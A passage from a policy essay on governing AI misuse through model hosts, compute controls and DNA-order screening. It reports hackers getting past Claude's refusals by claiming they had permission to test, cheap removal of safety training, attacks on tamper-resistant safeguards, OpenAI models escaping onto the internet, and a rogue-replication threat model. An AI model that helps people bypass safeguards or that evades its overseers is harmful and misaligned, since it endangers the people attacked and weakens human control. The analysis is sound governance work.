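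This comparison is weaker if distillation is easier than reverse engineering. DeepSeek successfully trained a small Qwen model on the answers of its larger R1 model, which suggests that distillation can be fairly easy. But few foreign customers are trying to build a rival model, so the danger of distillation hardly justifies excluding all of them. The letter also applied to foreigners from every country, although the rule it relied on concerns military intelligence in particular countries, including Russia and China.

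In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Letter to Commerce Department on frontier model export controls* (2026), four members of Congress asked Lutnick for the factual basis of his decision and whether unrestricted open-weight models had the same ability. A legal technology company sued on 23 June, and Commerce lifted the controls a week later with the question unresolved. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a process set out in law.

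### After the download

If Anthropic had published the weights on 9 June, an order three days later would have come too late to control the copies people had already downloaded. The owner of a private copy decides whether to keep logs and can remove the safeguards or ignore an update. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls can still help after publication, but only at the right chokepoints.

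A hacking program called ARTEX shows how a recall fails once people have copies. ARTEX is a harness rather than a model. It connects a model to hacking tools and divides an intrusion into tasks for several AI agents. Its developer, a Chinese engineer, took the code offline on 8 October 2026 after reports of abuse. Nine days later, a China-linked group that CrowdStrike calls VAPOR PANDA began a campaign with it.

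CrowdStrike's *VAPOR PANDA Uses AI-Driven ARTEX to Grow Global Espionage Campaign* (2026) reports that VAPOR PANDA combined ARTEX with DeepSeek and another commercial model. National Law Review's *VAPOR PANDA Using AI Pen Testing Platform to Enhance Hacking Speed* says CrowdStrike counted more than 200 target organisations, including foreign ministries and American defence companies. CrowdStrike saw attacks in at least 14 countries over 11 days. iTnews' *ARTEX AI hacking framework spreads to another China-linked group* reported that CrowdStrike had confirmed the hackers were active inside nine of the organisations. In a single intrusion, ARTEX's planning agents sent the model about 1.4 billion tokens.

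The finding is strong evidence that hackers use DeepSeek's models, but weaker evidence that they run downloaded copies. ARTEX works with almost any hosted service, and neither account of the campaign specifies where DeepSeek was running. If it ran on a company's service, that company could have noticed 1.4 billion tokens of hacking traffic and closed the account. If it ran on the hackers' own server, nobody else could have seen the requests.

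Attackers seem to choose models mainly for price and permissiveness. In a November alert, the FBI found that criminals using ARTEX mostly chose DeepSeek's cheaper Flash models because they were capable, inexpensive and did not visibly refuse when a user described the work as a security test, according to The Vanguard USA's *FBI Warns ARTEX AI Agents Automate Cyberattacks*. TeamT5, a Taiwanese research firm, gave similar reasons in NDTV's *Chinese Hackers Use DeepSeek To Scale Up Cyberattacks, Researchers Say*. The firm had recorded no incidents involving Kimi K3, which it thinks is too expensive for hackers to run. Hardware costs still prevent some misuse of the largest open-weight models, even though their developers can no longer prevent it.

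Criminals also use closed models. Bot Mutiny's *CrowdStrike Says Four Hacking Groups Used Claude and DeepSeek Models* (2026), which summarises a WIRED report, describes another CrowdStrike investigation, into four groups that attacked targets including Argentine health organisations between May and August. The groups mostly used versions of Claude, along with DeepSeek, and often got past the safeguards by claiming that they had permission to test the victim's security. Hosting a model therefore doesn't prevent misuse, but a host that has been deceived still has the logs and can close the account. CrowdStrike learned which models the groups used only because all four had left their own servers open to the public.

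### Hosts, libraries and routing services

Most people get open-weight models through companies other than the developer. A model library such as Hugging Face can delete a model's page, which stops new downloads from that site. In 2022, Hugging Face disabled downloads of GPT-4chan, a model trained on posts from an offensive message board, but people had already copied the file. Deletion is better at keeping a model from casual users than from determined ones, who can share copies directly.

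A company that sells access to somebody else's open-weight model can control its own service in nearly all the ways that Anthropic could control Fable 5, and it can add filters that the downloadable version lacks. A routing service such as OpenRouter can block a customer from many models at once, though the customer can still go directly to a company that hosts them.

An attacker needs only one willing host. Suppose ten companies host a model and each turns a certain attacker away 80 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that all ten do so is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent. If the hosts shared a list of banned customers, their decisions would be less independent and that chance would rise towards 80 percent. But a customer banned by mistake would then lose access to all ten.

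Cloud companies also rent out bare servers, on which customers install a model themselves. The company knows who pays the bill and how busy the chips are, but it usually can't read the prompts. It can disconnect the server if a victim complains, and rules on renting chips could require it to learn more about its customers in advance.

### Who is behind the account

Identity checks fail most easily when the customer is a company. The Atlantic Council describes a Financial Times report that OpenAI and Google had supplied AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent. The Pentagon lists all three companies as having likely ties to the Chinese military, but American export law doesn't prohibit their subsidiaries from buying AI services. The parent can therefore legally get access through a subsidiary with a different name and address.

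Other buyers lie to get access. Anthropic told a Senate committee that Alibaba had used about 25,000 fraudulent accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude. Thieves don't have to lie, because they can use someone else's key. A key is a kind of password that identifies a program to a hosted model and charges each request to an account. Amazon found criminals who used stolen keys to pay for AI agents that searched for more keys. An identity check can't catch this, because the account belongs to a real customer who passed it.

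The Atlantic Council wants AI companies and their resellers to find out who ultimately owns each business customer, and governments to track individuals who reappear at new firms. Ownership checks would easily expose the Singapore subsidiaries, but the law would also have to forbid sales to them. The checks would do little to stop people from using stolen keys. Hosts of open-weight models would also have to turn away customers who can buy the same model elsewhere, so few will adopt stricter checks unless their competitors must too.

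### Safeguards built into the weights

The classifiers that protected Fable 5 run alongside the model, so a downloaded copy would not include them. Only safeguards in the weights are copied with the model. The usual one is training the model to refuse, but this leaves the dangerous knowledge in place, and fairly brief fine-tuning can remove the refusals.

Some researchers have tried to make safeguards harder to remove. In *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) simulated fine-tuning attacks during training and adjusted the model until the attacks stopped working. They reported that the safeguards survived hundreds of fine-tuning steps, each a small adjustment of the weights. Qi and colleagues (2025) re-examined this kind of defence in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* and found that modest changes to the attack could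 defeat it. A developer who tests a defence against a few known attacks therefore learns little about the attacks other people will try.

A more promising approach is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens of text. Before training, they used a word list to find documents that might help someone make a biological weapon, then a classifier to decide which of these to remove. The filtered models did little better than guessing on questions about the removed material and lost no measurable ability elsewhere. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens of related text, more than ten times as much as earlier defences had withstood.

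The attack text amounted to about 0.05 percent of the original training data, so the experiment does not show what an attacker with more resources could achieve. The filtered models could also still use dangerous information when somebody supplied it, for example through a search tool.

Results also vary with the filter. Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) reduced a model's score on questions about dangerous weapons from 33.7 to 30.8 percent, where guessing would give 25. That removes only a third of the model's margin above chance. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping Capabilities with Token-Level Data Filtering*, removed individual tokens instead of whole documents, using medical knowledge as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. With this filtering, their largest models would need about 7,000 times as much computation to reach a given level in the subject. The effect grew with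 the size of the model, which is encouraging, but their largest had 1.8 billion parameters and Kimi K3 has about 1,500 times as many.

Filtering training data works better against biological misuse than against cyberattacks. A model can write good software without having read about dangerous pathogens, but much of the skill in attacking software is ordinary programming skill. Filtering also affects only future models. Someone who wants an unfiltered model can use one they downloaded earlier or one from a developer who didn't filter.

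### Stopping a system that nobody hosts

An AI agent may keep acting when nobody is directing it. Who can stop it depends on where the model runs, which may not be where the agent's other software runs. If that software is on a hijacked computer and sends its requests to a hosted model, the model's provider can stop the agent by closing the account, even if nobody finds the computer.

A provider has to notice a problem before it can switch off its models. OpenAI could have switched off its models at any time when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, but they roamed the internet unchecked for four days, according to the Office of Rep. Lieu's *AI models are escaping their cages. It's time for a kill switch* (2026). Lieu and a Republican colleague, Nathaniel Moran, introduced an AI Kill Switch Act the same month. CyberScoop reports that the bill would let the government's cybersecurity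 agency order frontier laboratories to install the means to slow, suspend or shut down their systems. This could make a laboratory's own off switch faster and more reliable, but it would not help with a stranger's copy of an open-weight model, which no laboratory can shut down.

If that copy runs on a rented server, the cloud company can disconnect it once somebody has traced it. If it runs on hijacked machines, their owners, internet providers and the police have to deal with it. Police have shut down large networks of hijacked computers before. In 2023 the FBI took over the servers that controlled Qakbot, a network of more than 700,000 infected computers, and used them to send out a program that removed the infection. But autonomous copies of a model might not need a shared command server, so the police might have to find each one separately.

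Clymer, Wijk and Barnes (2024) of METR argued in *The Rogue Replication Threat Model* that nothing decisive would stop such systems from multiplying, and that authorities would struggle to shut down well-hidden ones. Vermeer (2025) of RAND, an American research institute, examined drastic remedies such as shutting down the global internet and doubted they would work. Both arguments concern a situation nobody has yet observed. VAPOR PANDA's campaign had a human operator throughout, and the OpenAI models that escaped in July ran on the company's own service.

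For now, the size of the best open-weight models makes them easier to stop. A stolen copy of Kimi K3 would need a data-centre server, and the owner of such an expensive machine would probably notice somebody else using it. A model that fits on a home computer could run unnoticed in far more places, though it would be much less capable.

### Hosted, third-party-hosted and private copies

The four tests give very different results for the three kinds of copy.

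| Test | Hosted by the developer | Hosted by another company | Private copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can the controller see? | Yes: accounts, requests and logs | Each host sees its own customers, if it keeps logs | Only if the owner is careless or an attack leaves traces |
| Can it intervene? | Yes, for all users at once | Each host can, on its own service | Only by reaching the owner or the machine |
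| What is its coverage? | Every copy, unless someone steals the weights | The hosts that cooperate | Almost none |
| How long does it last? | As long as the service runs | Until the customer finds another host or a server | It ends with the download |

A government can control the first kind through a single company, as Lutnick did. To control the second, it needs many companies to cooperate, some of them in other countries. Their cooperation may limit petty fraud, since most fraudsters won't search long for a willing host, but it is too weak against a group that needs to succeed only once.

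How much these differences matter for a particular capability depends on the hardware it needs. Few people own a server that can run Kimi K3, so most of its users have to go through a host or rent a machine, and the company providing either can refuse them. Once a model with the same abilities fits on a home computer, users no longer need that company. Small open-weight models were a year or less behind the frontier when Epoch AI compared them in August 2025, and probably further behind by late 2026. For a year or more after a capability first appears, hosts and cloud companies may therefore still be able to refuse most of the people who want to misuse it.

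## Can control over computing power outlast the spread of models?

People can copy a model's weights as often as they like, but a chip has a fixed capacity, and any part of it that one person is using is unavailable to everyone else. The best-known case for controlling AI through its hardware, *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024), is based on this difference.

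The 2024 paper "Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence" gives four reasons why compute is easier to control than data, algorithms or finished models. Large clusters of AI chips are easy to detect because they need big buildings and a lot of power. In 2023 only about 140 data centres were as large as the kind that trained GPT-4. Whoever holds a chip can cut off other people's access to it. Regulators can count chips and measure their speed. Finally, few companies supply the chips. TSMC in Taiwan makes most advanced AI chips, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds, and Nvidia designs more than 90 percent of the AI processors in data centres. AI chips for data centres made up roughly one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022, so a rule about them needn't affect ordinary computing.

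### Licences, reports and locks

Governments can act before a chip reaches its buyer. The United States has required licences for sales of advanced chips to China since 2022.

They can also require reports on large training runs. President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the reporting threshold at 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but California and the EU still use such thresholds. Individuals can't afford a run of 10²⁶ operations. Sastry and colleagues assumed that Nvidia's H100 chip peaks at 990 trillion operations per second, that training uses 30 percent of this, and that an hour on the chip costs $5.60. At those rates, the run takes about 94 million chip-hours and costs roughly $520 million.

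Most developers rent their chips, so regulators could make cloud companies identify large customers. Billing records already show how much compute each customer uses, and network traffic can show whether it is used for training or for serving users. A cluster that serves users constantly exchanges data with the internet, while a training cluster mostly reads data stored nearby.

Sastry and colleagues also discussed controls on the chips themselves. A manufacturer could limit the fast connections between chips, so that buyers could run models but not assemble a large training cluster. It could make chips that stop working unless the owner renews a digital licence, or that start a large run only when several parties each enter a key. A chip could keep tamper-resistant records for its owner to show an inspector. In 2024 these were proposals that needed more research. A remote off switch would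 also give hackers a new target.

Location checks are further along. In late 2025 Nvidia developed optional software that uses the time a chip's messages take to reach Nvidia's servers to estimate the chip's location. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a query and its answer take 10 milliseconds in total, the chip is at most about 1,000 kilometres away. The owner can delay the answer but can't make it arrive sooner, so a distant chip can't pass as a nearby one.

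### How long a threshold lasts

Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today, and the computation needed to reach it falls by a factor of r each year. After t years, developers need 10²⁶ ÷ rᵗ operations, so the requirement falls tenfold after log 10 ÷ log r years. That is about 2.1 years if r is 3 and about 1.3 years if r is 6. A regulator that collects reports on every run of at least 10²⁶ operations would learn of the first developer to reach the capability but miss one who reached it two years later with about a tenth of the computation.

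Hardware also gets cheaper. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) cites estimates that each year efficiency triples and a dollar buys 1.3 times as much computation. At those rates, the cost of a fixed capability falls by a factor of 3.9 a year, so the $520 million run would cost about $34 million two years later.

Estimates of r vary widely. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a range of 2 to 6 from a 2024 study, and *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) estimates about 3.5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compared models' capabilities with their training compute and release dates. Its estimates for three model families ranged from 1, meaning no progress, to 50. Its estimate based only on models with the most efficient algorithms of their time was about 9.

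The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a paper from the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies catastrophic risks from AI. The paper measured how quickly the computation needed to reach each score on the Artificial Analysis index fell. The weighted average was a factor of about 60 a year, and the median was 16. The paper's forecast for the following year was about 20.

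| Source | Yearly fall in computation needed | Time for a tenfold fall |
|---|---|---|
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2 to 6 times | 3.3 to 1.3 years |
| *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* | 3 times | 2.1 years |
| *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* | 3.5 times | 1.8 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, most efficient models | 9 times (range 3 to 40) | 1.0 year (2.1 to 0.6) |
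| MIRI Technical Governance Team, forecast | 20 times (80% interval 2 to 200) | 0.8 years (3.3 to 0.4) |

These studies partly measure different things. Some try to isolate the effect of better training methods, while MIRI's approach also counts anything else that helps later developers catch up, such as distillation. In the forum discussion of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, a commenter found a yearly fall of 16 to 26 times reasonable, if slightly high, for the cost of reaching a benchmark score, but too high for algorithmic progress alone. The broader measure matters more to a regulator, since a developer who gets a dangerous capability through distillation still has it. But it probably overstates how fast the cost of real abilities falls, because developers can tune a cheap model to the benchmarks.

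A single yearly rate can also mislead. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) examined an earlier estimate that efficiency had improved 22,000-fold in ten years, or about 2.7 times a year, and found that gains depend heavily on scale. For a tiny model trained with 10¹⁶ operations, the ten-year gain could be as low as 20-fold, less than the 32-fold gain from hardware. The paper also attributed 72 percent of the measured gains, on a logarithmic scale, to the switch from an older design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. Developers with little compute may therefore benefit less than the average suggests, and future progress may come in jumps. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* reviewed the published estimates and also concluded that the compute required falls severalfold each year, but warned against trusting the specific numbers.

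Even with this uncertainty, regulators can't use one threshold both to track the largest training runs and to contain a fixed capability. The computation behind the largest runs has grown about fivefold a year, so a threshold meant to cover only those runs would have to rise fivefold each year. To keep covering a fixed capability, regulators would have to divide the threshold by about 3 each year. If both thresholds start at 10²⁶ operations, after two years they are 2.5 × 10²⁷ and 1.1 × 10²⁵, a 225-fold difference.

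The lower threshold soon becomes unworkable. After six years it would be about 1.4 × 10²³ operations, which 180 H100s can perform in a month. Plenty of universities and start-ups can rent that many, and the regulator would have to check all of them. Sastry and colleagues recommend excluding small-scale computing from such rules, to protect privacy and avoid burdening harmless users. They also point out that some specialised models needed little compute. AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein shapes, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train.

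### What chip controls did to Chinese developers

In October 2022 and October 2023 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security restricted China's ability to buy advanced chips and to make its own. In December 2024 it added controls on chipmaking equipment and high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need, as the law firm Covington explains in *US Department of Commerce Strengthens Export Controls on Advanced Computing* (2024).

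These controls contributed to a large gap in AI computing power. By late 2026 the United States had about 16 times as much as China and was producing about 50 times as much, according to an overview by 80,000 Hours, a non-profit group that favours slowing AI development if safety requires it. Yet the group estimates that Chinese models are only about six and a half months behind American ones.

A rough calculation shows how a sixteenfold shortage of compute can produce such a short lag. If the compute used in frontier training runs grows fivefold a year and efficiency triples, the frontier's effective compute grows 15-fold a year. A developer with a sixteenth of the compute is then about 12 months behind (log 16 ÷ log 15 years). 80,000 Hours cites a research estimate of 13 months from compute alone and attributes the difference between that and the shorter actual lag to distillation. The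 Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that distillation closes roughly half the gap, as much as having four times as many chips would. Four times as many chips would reduce the shortage in the calculation to fourfold and the lag to about 6 months.

A country's total computing power is only a loose guide to its largest training run, so the close match is partly luck. By the same calculation, the lag is hard to extend. Halving China's compute would add about three months, and a two-year lag would require a 225-fold shortage. Still, three months would be a substantial addition to an adaptation buffer of four to eight months.

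Chinese companies also kept getting American chips. 80,000 Hours expects these chips to provide about two-thirds of China's AI computing power by the end of 2027. In 2026 Chinese companies legally bought more than a million Nvidia graphics cards that fell just under the export limits. The American government also approved sales of the H200, one of Nvidia's top chips, although Beijing told its companies to hold off on buying it. One smuggling network relabeled Nvidia chips with an invented brand and moved or tried to move at least $160 million worth. Enforcement had some effect. Malaysia began requiring export permits after Washington threatened to restrict chip shipments there, and Chinese imports of servers from Malaysia and Singapore fell by about 80 percent.

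Renting chips abroad was the biggest way around US export controls. In 2025, four Chinese engineers flew to Malaysia with suitcases that each held 15 hard drives of training data. They planned to train a model on about 300 servers they had rented there and carry it home. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) explains why this seemed lawful. The 2023 rules barred exports to other countries "for an entity" with headquarters in China, but did not specify whether that included renting out the chips.

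### The rental rule of November 2026

The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, closed much of this channel. A supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to an overseas data centre that provides a "significant" amount of compute to companies based in China or other restricted countries. The requirement exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media. Most shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil also need a licence, unless the recipient is an American company.

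The law firm Morrison Foerster's guide *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the limit as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores 990 × 16, or about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 750 H100s. Data centres that share work over a network count as one.

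Suppliers must also find out who their customers' customers are. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a data centre's refusal to provide enough information is a warning sign that the supplier has to resolve before shipping. The rule can also cover chips a data centre already has, if the owner starts renting them to Chinese companies on this scale. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) adds that a Chinese developer can't avoid the limit by paying another company to train the model.

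The limit restricts frontier training much more than older capabilities. At 30 percent use, 750 H100s perform about 7 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. Epoch AI estimates that training Kimi K2.5 or DeepSeek-V3.2 took fewer operations than that, so a developer could still train a similar model within the limit. A training run of 10²⁶ operations would take the same chips about 14 years.

A court may find that the bureau exceeded its powers. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes the bureau's earlier advice that a company providing computing capacity doesn't ship anything to the user and so falls outside the export rules. The bureau had also supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed a new law. It now says the 2023 rules already prohibited such rentals.

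Chinese developers expect long delays. Moonshot rents most of its training compute abroad, according to *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report published in The Business Times on 26 November. An unnamed source says the company expects the interval between major releases to grow from six months to a year or more if it loses all that access. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until mid-2027. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November, but the launch could slip to early 2027 or later.

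These forecasts are weak evidence of what the rule has achieved so far. GLM-5.5 was already late when the rule took effect, partly because American companies had made their models harder to distil. VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) reports that data centres that already served Chinese customers have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence. ("SI", for superintelligence, is the American government's official term for AI.) Z.ai released GLM-5.4 four days after the rule took effect, and says this 750-billion-parameter model matches others with two to three trillion. If that is true, a more efficient design has already made up for part of the lost compute. However, Tom's Hardware, citing Bloomberg, reported spare rental capacity in Asia, which suggests that the rule quickly reduced Chinese demand.

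### Training on Chinese chips

Sastry and colleagues warned in 2024 that export controls could push China to build a supply chain without American technology. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei on systems that use its Ascend chips, while Moonshot plans to approach Chinese chipmakers about training models on their chips. But 80,000 Hours reports that only about 16 percent of Huawei's AI chips in 2026 used Chinese-made memory. The rest depended on stockpiles, smuggling or slower substitutes.

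Paul Triolo, a consultant, told VOA that 2027 would be critical in showing whether Huawei's systems can work reliably through long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap between Chinese and American models to widen at first, but thinks the change could eventually leave China less exposed to foreign restrictions. If he is right, tightening the rules gives the United States more control for a few years but less afterwards.

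### Training spread over many sites

A developer could try to hide a large training run by dividing it among many small sites. In ordinary training, the chips combine their changes to the weights after every step, which requires very fast connections. For a model with a trillion parameters, one uncompressed set of changes at 16 bits each is 2 terabytes and would take about four and a half hours to send over a 1-gigabit-per-second line. Newer methods let each site train alone for many steps before it exchanges a compressed update with the others.

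In 2024 the company Prime Intellect used such a method to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on a trillion tokens with machines on three continents. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, so this run took about 6 × 10²² operations, or about 1/1,700 of 10²⁶. Larger runs may have followed. Big companies also train single models across several of their own data centres, but they link them with fast private connections that are much easier to notice.

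Splitting a training run across sites doesn't reduce the number of chips it needs. To perform 10²⁶ operations in 90 days, a developer would need about 43,000 H100s, enough to fill 58 sites of 750 each, and somebody would probably notice. A run of 10²⁵ operations would need only six such sites. The November rule would count all six together because they share work, but only if an inspector discovered the connection between them. Training across many sites therefore threatens controls on fixed capabilities more than controls on the frontier.

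### Running many copies

Control over chips might still limit the damage after a model's weights are public, because some kinds of harm require running many copies of the model. Running ten thousand hacking agents or holding a million fraudulent conversations takes a great deal of hardware. Sastry and colleagues note that running a model for all its users generally takes many times more compute than training it.

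A single intrusion in VAPOR PANDA's hacking campaign involved 1.4 billion tokens. A model performs about two operations per active parameter for each token, so a model of Kimi K3's size would have needed 2.9 × 10²⁰ operations to process them. At 30 percent utilization, that would take about 270 hours on an H100 and cost about $1,500 in rent. Eight chips of that speed, with enough memory for the model, could finish in a day and a half. Ten thousand such intrusions in a month would occupy about 3,800 chips and cost about $15 million. These figures are rough, since chips generate text less efficiently than they train models, while software can save work by reusing earlier results. Still, a cloud company could easily overlook a single intrusion but would know if one customer was using 3,800 chips.

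The attackers could avoid attention by using many small hosts. Chips that train a model together have to exchange updates, but copies of a finished model can run without any contact with each other. A rule about large clusters would therefore miss a thousand copies running on separate hosts. A given attack also takes less computing power over time, so a fixed limit on the number of chips allows more attacks each year.

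Some attacks need only one copy of a model. Someone trying to make a biological weapon might need a model's advice on only a few difficult steps, and a thousand more copies would add little. Sastry and colleagues say a future model trained on biological data might identify new pathogens with very little compute. Anyone who has a finished attack program, such as those GLM-5.3 produced for Firefox, can reuse it without the model. Removing safeguards is also cheap. In a 2023 experiment cited by Sastry and colleagues, researchers spent $200 and used a single processor to strip the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 Chat.

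Compute limits work best against harm that grows with the number of copies of a model an attacker can run, such as mass fraud or simultaneous attacks on thousands of companies, but they do very little against an attacker who needs only one good answer from a model.

### How training and inference fare on the four tests

Governments can detect the largest training runs through cloud companies' records, chip sales and power use. They can intervene by denying a developer chips or cutting off its rented cluster. Rented compute is easier to take back than chips a developer already owns. Moonshot, for example, may lose its overseas servers in February 2027, but it can keep using any chips it owns. These controls cover most advanced chips while nearly all of them depend on a few American, Taiwanese and Dutch companies, but they will cover fewer if Huawei succeeds as an alternative supplier. Governments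 can keep this control over frontier models as long as the best models need the most compute. They lose it over any given capability within a few years as efficiency improves, and usually sooner, because a developer publishes the weights of a model that has that capability.

When a customer runs a model on rented chips, the cloud company can see that the customer is using thousands of them but usually not what for. Once it has a reason, it can disconnect a large customer within minutes. A single private server may escape notice, so control over inference covers operations that need thousands of rented chips well but almost no individual copies of a model. This control survives the publication of a model's weights, but it weakens gradually as cheaper inference and better home computers let people do more with hardware that nobody monitors.

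## Can harmful outputs be controlled whichever model produced them?

Someone who runs a model on hardware that nobody monitors still has to use its output before it can hurt anyone. A controller who can't reach the model may be able to act at that point, for example by refusing an order for DNA or removing an image. The same check works whether the output came from a hosted model, a private copy or a person, so the number of models in circulation matters less.

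How well harmful outputs can be controlled depends on what has to happen before they cause harm. Some require a physical step, such as building a virus from a design. Others need an intermediary, such as a platform that shows a faked image to strangers or a bank that pays out after a fraudulent phone call. Others act directly, like a program that breaks into a server as soon as an attacker sends it. Control is strongest in the first case and weakest in the last, because a DNA supplier can refuse an order before the virus exists, a platform usually acts after publication, and often only the target can stop a direct attack.

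The same output can belong in different groups, depending on how it is distributed. A faked nude posted on a social network needs a platform to host it, but nobody has to approve the same picture if the sender emails it to the victim's employer.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories order custom DNA from companies that build the sequence and ship it. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes how suppliers screen these orders by comparing the sequence with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and checking whether the customer looks suspicious. They then fill, delay or reject the order. Many large suppliers screen orders voluntarily. In June 2026, the heads of several leading AI companies signed an open letter asking the American government to make screening compulsory.

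On 5 November the US government issued a policy that requires recipients of federal money for life-science research, but not other buyers, to buy synthetic DNA only from certified suppliers, according to *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* by the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit group. Certified suppliers must verify their customers, report suspicious orders and screen with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has tested. Benchtop synthesisers, machines that make DNA inside the buyer's own laboratory, must also refuse any job the software hasn't authorised. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027.

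The policy doesn't cover privately funded buyers, who carry out about a quarter of American research on human pathogens, according to an estimate in *A risk-based framework to guide oversight of nucleic acid constructs*. *Securing the U.S. nucleic acid synthesis industry* explains that older laws still forbid suppliers to send certain regulated or export-controlled sequences to unauthorised people, whoever pays. Two bills in Congress would require wider screening. Wang (2026) reports in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* that Kevin Esvelt of MIT hopes suppliers will screen all their customers anyway. Screening everyone would be simpler than running two systems, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to pay for screening.

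The European Union has proposed a stricter rule. Its draft Biotech Act would require every company that sells or makes synthetic DNA in the EU to screen its orders, with fines of up to 5 percent of annual global revenue, according to Mehta and Hopkins's *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (2026). They expect the EU to adopt it in 2027. Austrian legislators were still debating the proposal in October, according to OTS's *EU-Ausschuss des Bundesrats* (2026). The United Kingdom has had voluntary screening guidance since 2024. Ministers have been considering a law, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*.

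### What the tests found

Each month since August 2025, suppliers have been able to test their screening software on 1,000 sequences from NIST. The score depends on 200 sequences that the software should flag and 200 that it should let through. NIST's *Biosecurity for Synthetic Nucleic Acid Sequences* gives a median sensitivity of 96.75 percent as of July 2026, which means the typical participant missed six or seven of the 200 dangerous sequences. Participants volunteer and know they are being tested, so suppliers as a whole probably do worse.

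NIST also placed twelve real orders for DNA that contained viral sequences. Suppliers asked further questions about nine and filled the other three without asking any. Those three suppliers may not have screened the orders, may have judged the sequences safe, or may have recognised NIST as a legitimate customer, so we can't conclude that screening failed for a quarter of the orders.

Screening did much worse in an undercover test. *Compounding asymmetries in nucleic acid synthesis screening* (Zakaria, Peresson and colleagues, 2026) reports that 36 of 38 suppliers filled orders connected with a dangerous virus for a fictitious organisation that had no laboratory. Twelve of those suppliers belonged to an industry consortium whose members promise to screen. The undercover result is more relevant to judging how much protection screening gives, because the orders tested the whole process of selling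 to a dishonest customer, while the monthly tests measure how well software sorts a list.

Better AI models also weaken screening, because a check that works for every model has to recognise whatever any of them can design. A study published in *Science* in October 2025 found that some proteins redesigned by AI could get past screening software in computer tests. The researchers didn't show that the designs would be dangerous, and screening companies released fixes before the paper appeared, according to Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable*. NIST ran laboratory experiments with harmless proteins and found that redesigned versions often had the right predicted structure but didn't necessarily work.

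### Buyers who choose the gap

If 90 percent of suppliers screen their orders, a buyer who picks a supplier at random has a 90 percent chance of being screened, but a buyer with harmful plans will look for a supplier that doesn't screen.

That buyer's chance of success depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose the buyer doesn't know which suppliers screen and tries them at random until an order succeeds or leads to an arrest, and that one refusal in five leads to an arrest. With 90 percent coverage, each order has a 10 percent chance of success and an 18 percent chance (0.9 × 0.2) of ending in an arrest. The buyer's chance of eventually succeeding is therefore 0.10 ÷ (0.10 + 0.18), or about 36 percent.

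| Suppliers that screen | One random order gets through | Persistent buyer, refusals have no consequences | Persistent buyer, one refusal in five leads to an arrest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | Nearly 100% | 56% |
| 90% | 10% | Nearly 100% | 36% |
| 99% | 1% | Nearly 100% | 5% |

The model assumes that screening never fails and that refusals are independent, so the exact figures matter little. But it shows that without reports to the police, even 99 percent coverage only delays a patient buyer. It also shows the value of keeping buyers uncertain about which suppliers screen, since a buyer who knows which ones don't will succeed every time.

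Monrad, Schmitt and Alexanian (2026), in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*, make this uncertainty a goal. They work for Sentinel Bio, a non-profit that wants more than 80 percent of suppliers to screen by 2030, and wants it to be hard for bad actors to tell which ones don't. This second aim is in tension with certification, because honest buyers need to know which suppliers have passed. But an uncertified supplier may still screen, so a register of certified suppliers would reduce the uncertainty without removing it.

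Judging by the available figures, the world is far below 80 percent. Zakaria and colleagues found that only 69 of more than 700 known suppliers have screening that outsiders can identify. That probably understates the share of orders that are screened, because large suppliers usually screen and handle more orders. China has about 34 percent of the world's suppliers, by ChinaTalk's count. It has no national screening rule, although some of its largest companies have joined the industry consortium.

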